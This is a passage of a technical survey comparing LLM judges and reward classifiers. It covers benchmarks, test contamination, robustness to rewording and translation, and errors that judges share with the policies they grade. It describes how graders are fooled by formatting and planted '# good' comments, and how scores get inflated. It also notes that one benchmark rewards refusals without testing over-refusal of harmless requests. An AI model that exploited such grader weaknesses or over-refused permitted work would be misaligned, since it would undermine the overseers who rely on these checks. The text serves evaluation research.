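Two explanations fit the table equally well. One is that working through an answer helps with mathematics and precise instructions. A judge can redo a calculation or look for the letter u before it gives a verdict, while a classifier has to produce its number in one step. The other is that the classifiers' lead on safety and focus comes partly from recognizing answers that were made bad on purpose. Mathematics and precise instructions are the only two domains in which all the bad answers are natural mistakes. In the others, the developers prompted models to produce at least some of them. When the developers tried different mixtures for factuality, natural mistakes were the hardest for graders to catch. Recognizing deliberate mistakes is less useful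 in training, where the policy's mistakes are natural.

A classifier's score also depends on its training data. Malik and colleagues trained classifiers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on two sets of comparisons. On focus, the one trained on Skywork's data scored 92.3, and the one trained on data from Ai2's Tülu 3 project scored 76.2, about the same as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 as judges. On factuality, the Skywork classifier scored 62.5 and the Tülu classifier scored 75.4. So a classifier's lead over judges in one of these domains may be due to its training dataset and may not hold for classifiers in general.

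The Tülu labels came from GPT-4o acting as a judge, not from people, which also makes the contrast between judges and classifiers less clear. The classifier trained on them scored 69.4 on the whole benchmark, while GPT-4o scored 64.9 as a judge. Malik and colleagues selected the best of several training runs, which slightly inflates the classifier's score. Still, training on 270,000 of a judge's verdicts may average out some of the noise in individual verdicts, and the classifier scores responses on a finer scale than whole numbers from 1 to 10.

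### What has changed since

The largest jump in scores came within weeks, from a classifier. Skywork-Reward-V2, which Liu and colleagues built on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 84.1 on RewardBench 2, and an experimental version with more data scored 86.5. They kept the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss but changed the data, selecting 26 million comparisons from a pool of 40 million. People checked a small core, and language models and earlier classifiers filtered or relabeled the rest, using that core as a guide.

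Liu and colleagues also measured how much human labels improved a classifier that averaged 71.0 across benchmarks. Comparisons by annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers added 0.4 points. Showing the annotators a description of what the user wanted and a guideline for that item raised the gain to 1.1. Letting them use search engines and language models as well raised it to 3.2. In a separate experiment, filtering by language models alone added 0.1. The larger gain when annotators could look things up fits the earlier point that a classifier learns its raters' mistakes.

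Judges have also improved, partly through better use of the same model. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with its reasoning mode off, on every domain except ties. It scored 71.7 with the benchmark's standard rating prompt. Adding one sentence about what matters in the domain raised the score to 74.7, mostly through gains of 12 points in mathematics and 3.3 in safety. Averaging eight ratings per answer instead raised it to 81.5, and doing both raised it to 83.6 at 5.3 times the cost. Anthropic's smaller and cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 scored highest, reaching 85.8 with both changes.

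Those figures pool all the prompts, so they can't be set beside the six-domain averages. Weighting the classifiers' published domain scores by the number of prompts puts them on nearly the same footing:

| Grader | Kind | Score without ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one rating | Judge | 71.7 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Classifier | 83.0 |
| GPT-5.4, added sentence and eight ratings | Judge | 83.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, added sentence and eight ratings | Judge | 85.8 |
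| Skywork-Reward-V2, 26 million comparisons | Classifier | 89.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, experimental version | Classifier | 91.1 |

On these numbers, the best classifier of mid-2025 still scores higher than well-prompted judges from 2026, at a small fraction of their running cost. This might not hold if judges do better with their reasoning switched on, or if the Skywork scores are inflated, a possibility discussed below.

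A Stanford database lists results for 188 systems on RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues' benchmark, and marks it as not yet saturated. An up-to-date ranking is still hard to assemble because newer papers often change the rules, so two reported "RewardBench 2 scores" can come from quite different tests. *CE-RM* (2026) leaves out graders that can only compare two answers at a time, because the benchmark doesn't suit them. *RM-OPD* (2026) includes such graders by splitting each prompt into three comparisons and requiring the good answer to win all of them, so guessing would score 12.5% instead of 25%. The paper also uses only the mathematics and safety prompts, a third of the total.

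*OSReward* (2026) tests graders on computer-use agents, which RewardBench 2 doesn't cover. Claude Opus 4.8, used as a judge, was the most accurate at 89.7%, just below the roughly 90% that the paper describes as a common working threshold for use in training. A different grader led on balanced accuracy, which gives good and bad outcomes equal weight.

### Benchmarks that change the order

Other benchmarks rank the same graders differently. Liu and colleagues collected these scores, all in percent:

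| Grader | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | PPE preference | PPE correctness | RMB | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (judge) | 86.7 | 64.9 | 67.7 | 67.1 | 73.8 | 59.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (judge) | 84.2 | 64.7 | 67.3 | 69.2 | 70.6 | 64.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 (classifier) | 94.3 | 75.3 | 63.6 | 61.9 | 69.4 | 66.5 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (classifier) | 95.1 | 76.5 | 64.2 | 64.4 | 70.5 | 70.2 |
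| Skywork-Reward-V2, experimental (classifier) | 97.8 | 86.5 | 79.8 | 87.2 | 89.3 | 83.4 |

Excluding the last row, the classifiers score about ten points higher than the judges on both versions of RewardBench, but lower on Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). Frick, Li and colleagues describe PPE's two parts in *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*. One has 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The other has 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each, which a program or answer key can mark as right or wrong. PPE uses neither deliberately corrupted answers nor labels from language models. LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, argues that such answers don't represent what a grader encounters in training, and that such labels introduce bias even if people check them afterwards.

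It is surprising that the two judges did three or four points better than the classifiers on the votes, because classifiers are trained to predict which answer people prefer, while the judges are general models with no dedicated training for it. The older classifiers were trained on much smaller datasets with a different mix of prompts and raters, so they may have learned those raters' preferences too narrowly.

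RMB covers 49 practical applications with 25,845 test items, according to *Reason Only When Needed* (2026). GPT-4o narrowly led the older classifiers on RMB too. The benchmark's harmlessness results are the most useful because they contradict RewardBench 2. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter classifier scored 96.9 on RewardBench 2's safety domain, against 86.2 for GPT-4o. On RMB's task of picking the most harmless of several answers, the same classifier scored 59.9 and an earlier version of GPT-4o scored 68.2. RewardBench 2's design may explain some of this difference. In its safety items, the correct answer always declines the request, at least in part, and the three wrong answers always comply. A grader that simply favoured refusals would get nearly full marks, and the domain has no items that test whether it also favours refusing harmless requests.

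JudgeBench consists of pairs of answers to hard questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, with one correct answer in each pair. Reasoning helps judges a great deal on this benchmark. Liu and colleagues list OpenAI's o3-mini at 74.8% on its low reasoning setting and 86.2% on high. The gain was large on reasoning questions (69.4% to 89.8%) and much smaller on knowledge questions (63.0% to 67.5%), where thinking longer does little for a judge that never learned the relevant fact.

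o3-mini and the classifier differ in more than reasoning, so comparing them does not isolate its effect. *CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) isolated it better by training one 14-billion-parameter model on preference pairs and testing it with and without written reflection before the final verdict. Reflection raised the model's score from 90.5% to 92.8% on RewardBench and from 65.2% to 71.6% on JudgeBench. The model's confidence in its immediate verdict also predicted whether that verdict was right. When it reflected only if unsure, it scored 92.4% and 69.1%, keeping most of the gain on both benchmarks while generating much less text.

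Classifiers also took most of the top places in *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), which tests longer answers. Many strong general models ranked in the middle, but generative models led on the reasoning subset. The RewardBench 2 table shows the same split, so it isn't specific to one set of prompts.

These reversals reflect a disagreement about what to measure. Across the graders that Liu and colleagues tested, scores on PPE's human votes had a correlation of 0.03 with scores on RewardBench 2. A classifier's accuracy at predicting votes is therefore almost no guide to how well it picks the accurate or obedient answer. The two targets suit different uses. Correctness matters more than popularity for medical advice, but for a letter of condolence, people's reactions may be all there is to go on. Tests of correctness are also limited because they need questions with known answers, while developers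 mostly use judges and classifiers where no answer key exists.

### How far to trust the Skywork scores

In the table above, one 8-billion-parameter classifier leads on every benchmark, even though results barely agree across benchmarks. Its 79.8% on single votes from strangers is well above the 60 to 70% ceiling that annotator disagreement put on older preference sets. Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, suspected that the classifier's training data included some of the test material. Skywork had released the model but not its data, so Wang looked for indirect evidence.

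JudgeBench's knowledge questions include an instruction to write the letter of the chosen option five times in a row, as in "KKKKK". The repetition makes answers easier to extract but has no bearing on which one is right, so Wang deleted the instruction and the repeated letters from all 154 pairs and ran the classifiers again. Four other Skywork classifiers lost between 4.6 and 5.9 points, but the experimental version lost 13.6 points (21 pairs), falling from 80.5% to 66.9%. That put it below the related version trained on fewer comparisons, which scored 70.1%.

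A drop that large suggests the classifier had adapted to the wording of the test. Wang doesn't treat it as proof that the training data contained test items, and the result covers only one part of one benchmark. But it removes the classifier's clearest advantage over reasoning judges, its score on these knowledge questions. The RewardBench 2 result is harder to dismiss because that benchmark appeared only about a month before the Skywork paper, while most of the others had been public since 2024. The sibling model that did better on Wang's test scored 84.1 on RewardBench 2, so some of the improvement over older classifiers is probably real.

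Judges can have the same problem, and outsiders are even less able to check for it. RewardBench 2's prompts and answers have been online since mid-2025, so any general model trained later may have been trained on them. Even a little exposure can raise a score substantially. *VERA* (2026) took an 8-billion-parameter judge that had become bad at recognising appropriate refusals and trained it briefly on 300 randomly chosen RewardBench 2 items. The judge's accuracy on separate safety items from the same benchmark rose from 49.6% to 80.6%, while its agreement with human verdicts on a different benchmark fell from 66.4% to 65.7%.

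### Labels, prompts and scoring rules

Language models that helped label a benchmark can still make many errors when tested on it as judges. GPT-4o labelled the answers in RewardBench 2's factuality domain, and an item stayed in only if Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the same answer as most accurate. As judges in that domain, GPT-4o scored 56.8 and Claude scored 73.3. Claude was marked wrong on about a quarter of the items, though it had earlier agreed with the label on all of them.

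The most likely reason is that they had to answer a different question. The labelling prompts were about accuracy, but accuracy is only one of six qualities listed in the benchmark's rating prompt, which are the same six as in the MT-Bench prompt, so a fluent answer with one false claim can still score well. A judge's benchmark score therefore depends on both the model and the prompt. In practice this helps the judge, since a developer can write a better prompt, but it makes published comparisons with classifiers unfair in a direction that is hard to predict. The sentences that Lail and Markham added gave the judge information about what each domain was testing, which a classifier doesn't receive.

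If GPT-4o and Claude make the same factual error, their agreement also keeps the item in the benchmark with the wrong label, and a grader that judges it correctly loses a point. Accuracy near the top of the scale therefore partly measures agreement with those two models.

Ties also hurt judges more than classifiers, because a judge that rates answers in whole numbers from 1 to 10 often gives two answers the same score. Malik and colleagues gave half a point when the right answer tied with one other. Lail and Markham gave no credit for such a tie, and 20.4% of their prompts ended in a tie when GPT-5.4 rated each answer once. The choice of rule could change that judge's accuracy by up to ten percentage points. Averaging eight ratings reduced ties to 4.5%, which probably explains a good part of the gain from averaging.

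The method of averaging can change whether a judge or a classifier scores higher. Liu and colleagues gave JudgeBench's four subjects equal weight, which put o3-mini ahead of their experimental classifier by 86.2 to 83.4. Zhilin Wang points out that the official method weights every pair equally. By that method, the classifier scores about 82 and o3-mini 80.9. Different papers can also report very different scores for the same model. On RM-Bench, a benchmark about content and style, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 74.5 in Liu and colleagues' table and 61.0 in Zhu and colleagues'. A gap of a few points between a judge's score in one paper and a classifier's score in another is therefore not evidence that one is better.

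### From a benchmark score to a better policy

Benchmark scores predict best-of-N results fairly well. Malik and colleagues had one model, an early version of Tülu 3 8B, write 16 answers to each question from seven standard tests. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest, and the researchers measured how often the selected answers were correct. This accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 with RewardBench 2 scores. Scores in the factuality domain were the most predictive, and scores in the mathematics domain predicted mathematics and coding results especially well.

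Two features of the experiment made a high correlation more likely. The reward models ranged from very weak to very strong, which makes any relationship easier to see. The researchers also chose a weak model to write the answers, because stronger models got so many right that the grader's choice hardly mattered. The benchmark may therefore be less useful to a developer choosing between two good graders for a strong policy.

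The relationship mostly disappears in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues ran proximal policy optimisation (PPO) with 17 reward models, each time starting from the same version of Tülu 3, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tülu, trained on similar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
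| Same, but poor graders | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tülu, trained on different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |

In the first row, graders almost 19 points apart on the benchmark produced policies about one point apart. The best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.6. A benchmark can identify graders bad enough to do damage, such as those in the second row, which the researchers trained on deliberately reversed labels, but this one gave no useful ranking of the graders above that level.

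The three reward models in the last row had the highest benchmark scores of the 17 and were also the best at best-of-N, yet they barely improved the policy. The one with the top benchmark score, 72.9, raised the policy's score only from 54.1 to 54.5. Weakening the penalty on distance from the starting policy didn't close the gap. Malik and colleagues attribute it to the reward model and the policy coming from different model lines, although Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model and differ only in their later training.

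The cause is unclear. The best-of-N test used answers from the same version of Tülu that PPO started from, so these reward models could evidently rank that policy's ordinary answers. The problem must lie in the size of the score differences, which best-of-N ignores, or in the new kinds of answers that appear during training. The first possibility is plausible because reward variance depends on the policy as well as the grader. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models tend to rank answers from their own base model a little higher than other reward models do, but didn't test whether this affects training.

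They advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the finished grader. A developer who prompts another company's model as a judge can't do that, and the judge will nearly always come from a different model family than the policy. Whether this leads to the same loss is unknown, because all 17 graders in these runs were trained reward models. Accuracy is an unreliable guide for judges as well. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used judges as the reward in training and found that those with better judgments did not always produce better policies.

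## Tests with altered and unfamiliar inputs

A grader in use receives inputs that differ from those its developer built or tuned it on. This is called *distribution shift*. In the rice example, a response might give the same advice with headings and bullet points. The question might be in Portuguese, about wild mushrooms, or much harder, such as how long a vacuum-packed rice dish stays safe at a given temperature. A grader can handle a change of format well but a change of subject, language or difficulty badly, so each kind of change needs its own tests.

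### Length and formatting

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether graders still catch a wrong answer when it looks better than the right one. For chat, mathematics and code, GPT-4o wrote both answers, so a grader can't succeed by recognising a stronger model's writing. In one example, the right answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one says entanglement. An 8-billion-parameter classifier scored the right answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66.

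RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts, including harmless questions that sound alarming, for which the wrong answer is a refusal. RewardBench 2 does not test this case. Each answer has a short version, a detailed version, and a detailed version with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. RM-Bench compares every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one, which makes nine comparisons per prompt, and guessing scores 50%. The right answer has the more elaborate style in the three "easy" comparisons, the same style as the wrong answer in the three "normal" ones, and the less elaborate style in the three "hard" ones.

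| Grader | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| Same, experimental version | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

The top row is the classifier with the best average in 2024. On hard pairs it did worse than guessing, and in mathematics it chose the right answer 28.4% of the time. SOLAR, a model trained directly on preference pairs, has the opposite bias and does best when the right answer is the plainer one. Nemotron's correctness scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily in mathematics and code, even though it scores verbosity separately, which should keep length out of the correctness score.

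The last three rows are 2025 classifiers by Liu, Zeng and colleagues. Much of their improvement probably comes from better data. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on Skywork's older comparisons and got 42.4% on hard pairs. Its overall average was close to that of Skywork's own classifier, which is three times the size. The 93.5% should be read with some caution because the same experimental classifier had apparently adapted to the wording of JudgeBench.

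Judges have been tested less in this way. *RM-OPD* reports RM-Bench scores for two prompted 7-billion-parameter judges without separating easy from hard pairs. Averaged over safety, mathematics and code, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 65.1 and a DeepSeek model that reasons at length scored 72.5. The 2024 Skywork classifier averaged 70.3 on the same three domains, so small judges had no general advantage.

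Appearances can mislead large judges too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that rated a code package 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised it as idiomatic, even though the package never released the memory it used. A human expert gave it 1. In another case, the judge described code as defensive even though the code silently discarded every error.

### Rewording, typos and noise

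In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered items from the original RewardBench in 28 ways that should leave the ranking unchanged. They paraphrased text, added typos, put spaces around punctuation and translated English into Spanish and back. Some changes were more adversarial, such as adding the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct program and "# good" to every line of the faulty one.

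The tests covered seven classifiers and three generative reward models. Both kinds lost similar amounts of accuracy, and in many cases adversarial changes to the inputs pushed accuracy below chance. All three generative models had been trained specifically to judge, so the result doesn't cover general-purpose models that are only prompted to do so.

The clearest failure involved an accidental formatting pattern in RewardBench's mathematics items, where every right answer appears in a box and every wrong one follows the heading "# Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%. Some of the high RewardBench scores in the previous section therefore reflect formatting that the classifiers had learned to recognise. The classifier that was most accurate on the original items lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes.

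Developers can reduce this problem in training. Wu and colleagues added a penalty for scoring an answer differently from its paraphrase:

loss = (score − label)² + α × (score − score of the paraphrase)²

The larger α is, the more the classifier has to treat the two alike. With α at 10, altering chat items lowered accuracy by an average of 7.9 points instead of 15.3, and altering reasoning items lowered it by 15.8 instead of 20.7. The benefit extended to changes quite unlike paraphrasing. But accuracy on unaltered chat items dropped by about three points, and the new classifier was slightly less accurate on safety items even when they were altered (73.1% against 75.3%). When each classifier chose the best of 64 answers, a Llama judge preferred the new classifier's choices in up to 59% of cases.

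*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured losses of confidence as well as changed verdicts. It compared the Bradley-Terry probability that a grader gives to the right answer before and after an alteration. The effect size is the average fall in that probability divided by the standard deviation of the falls, so a negative value means that confidence rose.

They audited 26 graders, of which 21 were classifiers and three were prompted judges: Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-8B. The other two were models trained directly on preference pairs. This table summarises their results on RM-Bench's chat items for six of the ten alterations:

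| Alteration | Classifiers with a significant fall (of 21) | Median effect, classifiers | Judges with a significant fall (of 3) | Median effect, judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos in the prompt | 11 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Irrelevant link in the prompt | 12 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Longer answers | 2 | −0.04 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Markdown formatting | 6 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.17 |
| Synonyms in the answers | 17 | 0.33 | 2 | 0.11 |
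| Translated answers | 18 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.23 |

Noise, synonyms and translation disturbed the classifiers more than the judges, but length and Markdown had the opposite effect. Two of the three judges are much larger than almost all the classifiers, which could explain part of the difference. But the audit includes one pair that shares a model, with Qwen3-8B serving both as a judge and as the base of the Skywork classifier.

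That pair shows the same pattern. Synonyms (0.35 against 0.11) and translation (0.44 against 0.14) hurt the classifier more than the judge. Longer answers lowered the judge's confidence (0.21) and raised the classifier's (−0.20), and Markdown had a similar effect. Training on comparisons seems to have made this model less sensitive to presentation and more sensitive to the exact words. This is only one pair, though, and the audit does not include the strongest judges of 2026.

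Effect sizes also need to be read alongside accuracy, because a grader that barely distinguishes two answers has little confidence to lose. Zang and colleagues found much smaller effects in mathematics and code than in chat and safety, and concluded that graders are more robust in objective subjects. Another explanation is that many graders were already close to guessing in those subjects. The best classifier of 2024 averaged only 60.6% in mathematics and 54.5% in code on the same benchmark.

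Zang and colleagues also used each of ten graders to train two policies, one under normal conditions and one with altered prompts and answers, and had GPT-5 compare the two. The alterations did more damage to policies trained against graders with larger effect sizes, with a rank correlation of −0.88. The researchers had picked five robust and five fragile graders, which made a strong correlation more likely. The comparison measures only the damage from the alterations, so a fragile grader could still train the better policy under normal conditions.

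### The order of the answers

A judge that sees two answers together can favour whichever comes first, a bias that a classifier avoids by scoring each answer separately. Liu, Xu and colleagues report that this position bias varies between judges and tasks and is worst when the two answers are close in quality. Human raters also disagree most on these pairs, so their labels are least useful for correcting the judge where it is least reliable.

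Position bias comes from the pairwise format, and a generative reward model that compares two answers can have it too. A developer can run every comparison in both orders, which doubles the computation, or ask for a separate rating of each answer. Separate ratings remove the bias but require the judge to keep a consistent scale across answers.

### New subjects

Classifiers may do worse on unfamiliar subjects because their base model learned to predict text, while the layer that outputs a score has to learn a different task from a much smaller dataset. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), this mismatch impairs generalisation. A generative judge still produces text, so learning to judge is closer to its earlier training.

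Some developers have tried to preserve the base model's general features while training the classifier, but this does not guarantee robustness. In Zang and colleagues' audit, three classifiers from one such project, GRM, were among the six that translation affected most.

*GRAM* (2025) compared a classifier and a generative model directly. The classifier was more accurate on 1,000 held-out comparisons from Unified-Feedback, the familiar dataset, while the generative model was more accurate on 3,000 items from RewardBench. This pattern is expected from the mismatch argument.

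Liu, Xu and colleagues collected results from two studies in which the classifier and the generative grader shared a base model. Nearly all the tests used best-of-N, so the figures are the percentage of selected answers that were correct. Many were read from published graphs.

| Test | Shift from training | Classifier | Generative grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | None | 37.0 | 45.3 |
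| GSM8K (school mathematics) | None | 91.0 | 93.4 |
| MATH500 | None | 80 | 87 |
| MATH500, with guided search | None | 65 | 68 |
| AIME 2024 | None | 30 | 33 |
| MATH500, second study | Harder mathematics | 39.0 | 44.6 |
| MMLU | New subjects | 53.0 | 56.1 |
| GPQA physics | New subject | 64 | 73 |
| LiveCodeBench | New subject | 62 | 66 |

The generative grader outscored the classifier on every test. Its average lead was 4.7 points on familiar material and 5.4 on unfamiliar material, a difference too small to suggest that it handles unfamiliar material especially well. These graders learned to recognise correct solutions, a task where working through the steps helps, whereas *GRAM* trained on general preferences. That may be why the classifier kept its advantage on familiar material only in *GRAM*.

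Generative graders also have trouble applying their training to new subjects. *RM-OPD* trained a reasoning model to judge mathematics, code and safety, then tested it on chat. The untrained model scored 59.4%. Ordinary training on the three subjects lowered that to 58.1%, and the paper's own method raised it to 61.0%. Training on mathematics alone raised the model's score on judging code by almost five points but lowered its score on safety by three.

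How well a grader transfers to a new subject seems to depend more on how close that subject is to the one it was trained on than on how the grader gives its verdict. Liu, Xu and colleagues cite a step-by-step grader trained on mathematics that transferred well to physics and chemistry but did much worse in psychology and history. Changing the prompts can matter even within general chat. Malik and colleagues got weaker policies from reward models trained on mismatched prompts.

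### New languages

Liu, Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which translating only the prompts into other languages reduced the accuracy of a classifier with a multilingual base model only slightly, from 72.3% to 70.3%. Replacing some words in the answers with random ones reduced it more, to 65.7%.

Translated answers are harder for both kinds of grader to assess. In Zang and colleagues' audit, translation significantly reduced the confidence of all three judges and 18 of the 21 classifiers, and it was the most damaging alteration for the typical classifier. Translation did less harm when the answers were also longer and formatted in Markdown, with ten classifiers and no judges losing significant confidence. Perhaps the extra detail made right and wrong answers easier to tell apart.

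The right and wrong answers in this test were the same as in English, so it measures whether a verdict stays the same after translation. It does not measure whether the verdict would satisfy speakers of the other language, which is important for tone or politeness. A letter of condolence that reads well in English may be too familiar in Japanese, and a grader that approves both versions could be wrong about the Japanese one.

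### Harder problems

Judges lose accuracy as problems get harder, even though nobody has trained them to judge the easier ones. Liu, Xu and colleagues prompted ten language models to decide whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct. OpenAI's o3 was right 96.5% of the time on MATH500 and 84.5% on the harder OlympiadBench. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 73.5% to 54.7%. Every judge did worst on a third set, where o3 scored 79.6% and Llama 51.8%.

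Classifiers also have difficulty with unfamiliar inputs. According to the survey, graders trained on GSM8K or MATH problems become less accurate on competition problems. But the survey also cites an experiment in which graders trained only on easier problems improved results on harder ones by 8 to 10% compared with choosing the most common answer.

The strongest evidence that written reasoning helps under distribution shift comes from a related task. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studied *critics*, the additional models that proximal policy optimisation trains to provide a baseline. A critic reads an unfinished solution and estimates how likely the policy is to reach the right answer from there. Critics usually give a number immediately, but the ones in this paper reason in writing before giving a whole number from 0 to 10.

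They trained both kinds on the same set of mathematics problems, DeepScaleR, and measured the mean squared error of their estimates on that set and three others:

| Problems | Reduction in error | Error, reasoning first | Error, immediate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (no shift) | 20% | 0.053 | 0.067 |
| MATH500 (mild shift) | 39% | 0.080 | 0.131 |
| AIME 2024 (moderate shift) | 52% | 0.025 | 0.052 |
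| GPQA (large shift) | 49% | 0.030 | 0.058 |

The relative advantage more than doubles under shift, although it doesn't rise at every step. The largest absolute improvement is on MATH500, where the shift is mild. Both critics have small errors on AIME, possibly because the policy fails most of those problems and a low estimate is usually close to correct. When the initial error is that small, a large percentage reduction can be a small absolute improvement.

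Critics estimate future reward rather than grade finished answers, so the result applies to graders only by analogy. Both have to find mistakes in reasoning, but a critic must also account for how capable the policy is. GPT-5, prompted without any training for the task, had an error of 0.129 even when given information about the policy, more than twice that of the trained 8-billion-parameter critic. Shan and colleagues contrast this with prompted models' success at judging finished answers.

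### When a judge's prompt overfits

A judge can overfit even without training on preference labels, because its developer usually revises the prompt until the verdicts agree with some labelled examples. The developer keeps revisions partly because they suit those particular examples, so after enough rounds the prompt can fit the examples' quirks, much as a classifier can fit noise in its training data.

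Wahi's code-quality judge rated directories of code from 1 to 5. After tuning on 15 directories, it matched the human score exactly on 80% of them. With the same prompt, it matched on 51.9% of the full suite of 54 repositories. The full suite includes the original 15, so these percentages imply 12 matches among those 15 and about 16 among the other 39, or 41%.

Overfitting may not account for the whole gap. Senior engineers had scored the first 15 directories, but a language model calibrated to their scores had labelled the 39 new ones, so some of the disagreements could be the labelling model's mistakes. The sample is also small, so each directory shifts the result by almost two percentage points.

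Wahi then tried to improve agreement on the full suite over six rounds, including the baseline. Four attempts at better instructions, such as stricter definitions and score caps for known defects, left agreement between 42.6% and 46.3%, no better than the 46.3% baseline. The only gain came from asking the judge to explain before scoring. When it scored first, its explanation could only justify a number it had already given. Reversing the order raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9% with the same rubric.

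A developer can check whether a tuned prompt generalises by keeping some labelled examples out of the tuning and testing the prompt on them. In a separate test, Wahi used 81 cases to tune the prompt of an agent that edits contracts. The agent's pass rate rose by 11.1 points on those cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases, so prompt tuning can generalise. But a developer with only 15 examples has almost none to spare for checking.

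### Reasoning, size and the underlying model

When a large reasoning judge beats a small classifier on unfamiliar inputs, the cause could be its reasoning, its size or its pretraining. *reWordBench* and most of *Reward Auditor* compare finished models that differ in all three. The study by Wang and colleagues described earlier is better controlled because it used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for both graders. The two studies in the survey's table are also better controlled.

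Shan and colleagues controlled for size most thoroughly. They trained critics of each kind from one model family, at sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and repeated every run ten times. Larger models made the reasoning critics more accurate but barely changed the others. The reasoning critics had extra help, including sample reasoning from GPT-5 and a note about the policy's size and success rate. Removing that note raised their error from 0.051 to 0.058, still below the other critics' 0.067.

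Size does matter for classifiers on other tasks. Among the Skywork classifiers built on Qwen3, accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs rose from 54.8% at 0.6 billion parameters to 70.1% at 8 billion. Switching to a Llama model of about the same size added 16 points, more than the thirteenfold increase in size had. When a judge and a classifier come from different model families, readers can easily mistake an effect of the model family for an effect of the grading method.

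The cleanest way to test what reasoning adds to a prompted judge is to switch it on and off in the same model, as Liu, Xu and colleagues did with Qwen3-8B. Reasoning raised the model's average score at solving mathematics and coding problems from 25.0% to 65.8%. Its accuracy at judging code rose from 69.5% to 81.3%, but its accuracy at judging mathematics rose only from 69.4% to 71.0%, and fell slightly on the hardest mathematics set. GPT-4o solved only 18.0% of the problems but judged mathematics with 75.3% accuracy, higher than Qwen3-8B with reasoning.

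## Measurements of errors that models share

A judge that makes the same mistakes as the policy rewards them, as in the smell-test example. To study how often models share errors, some researchers compare models' mistakes on questions with known answers. Others test whether judges favour their own answers or those from their own family, meaning models in the same line from the same developer.

### Agreement beyond chance

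The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two models are both right or both wrong. It misleads for accurate models, which agree on most items just by being right. *Error consistency*, a measure from research on image classifiers, corrects for this:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

expected agreement = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂)

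Here a₁ and a₂ are the two models' accuracies, and the expected agreement is what they would reach if their errors were independent. Suppose two equally accurate judges each mark the same 100 answers as right or wrong:

| Judges | Errors each | Errors in common | Raw agreement | Expected agreement | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate, mostly different errors | 10 | 2 | 84% | 82% | 0.11 |
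| 90% accurate, mostly the same errors | 10 | 8 | 96% | 82% | 0.78 |
| 60% accurate, mostly the same errors | 40 | 32 | 84% | 52% | 0.67 |

Two accurate judges that share a fifth of their errors can agree on 84% of items, and so can two weak judges that share four fifths of theirs. Error consistency distinguishes these cases. Many studies instead report the ordinary correlation between two judges' errors, which equals error consistency when the judges are equally accurate.

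Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out two weaknesses of error consistency. It treats two different wrong answers as agreement, and it ignores how confident each model was. Their own measure for multiple-choice questions, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement or CAPA, has the same outer formula but redefines both terms:

observed agreement = average over questions of the sum, over the options, of p₁ × p₂

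expected agreement = q₁ × q₂ + (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × average of 1 ÷ (number of options − 1)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models give an option, and q₁ and q₂ are the average probabilities that they give the right option. The last factor in the second formula is the chance that two models picking wrong options at random pick the same one.

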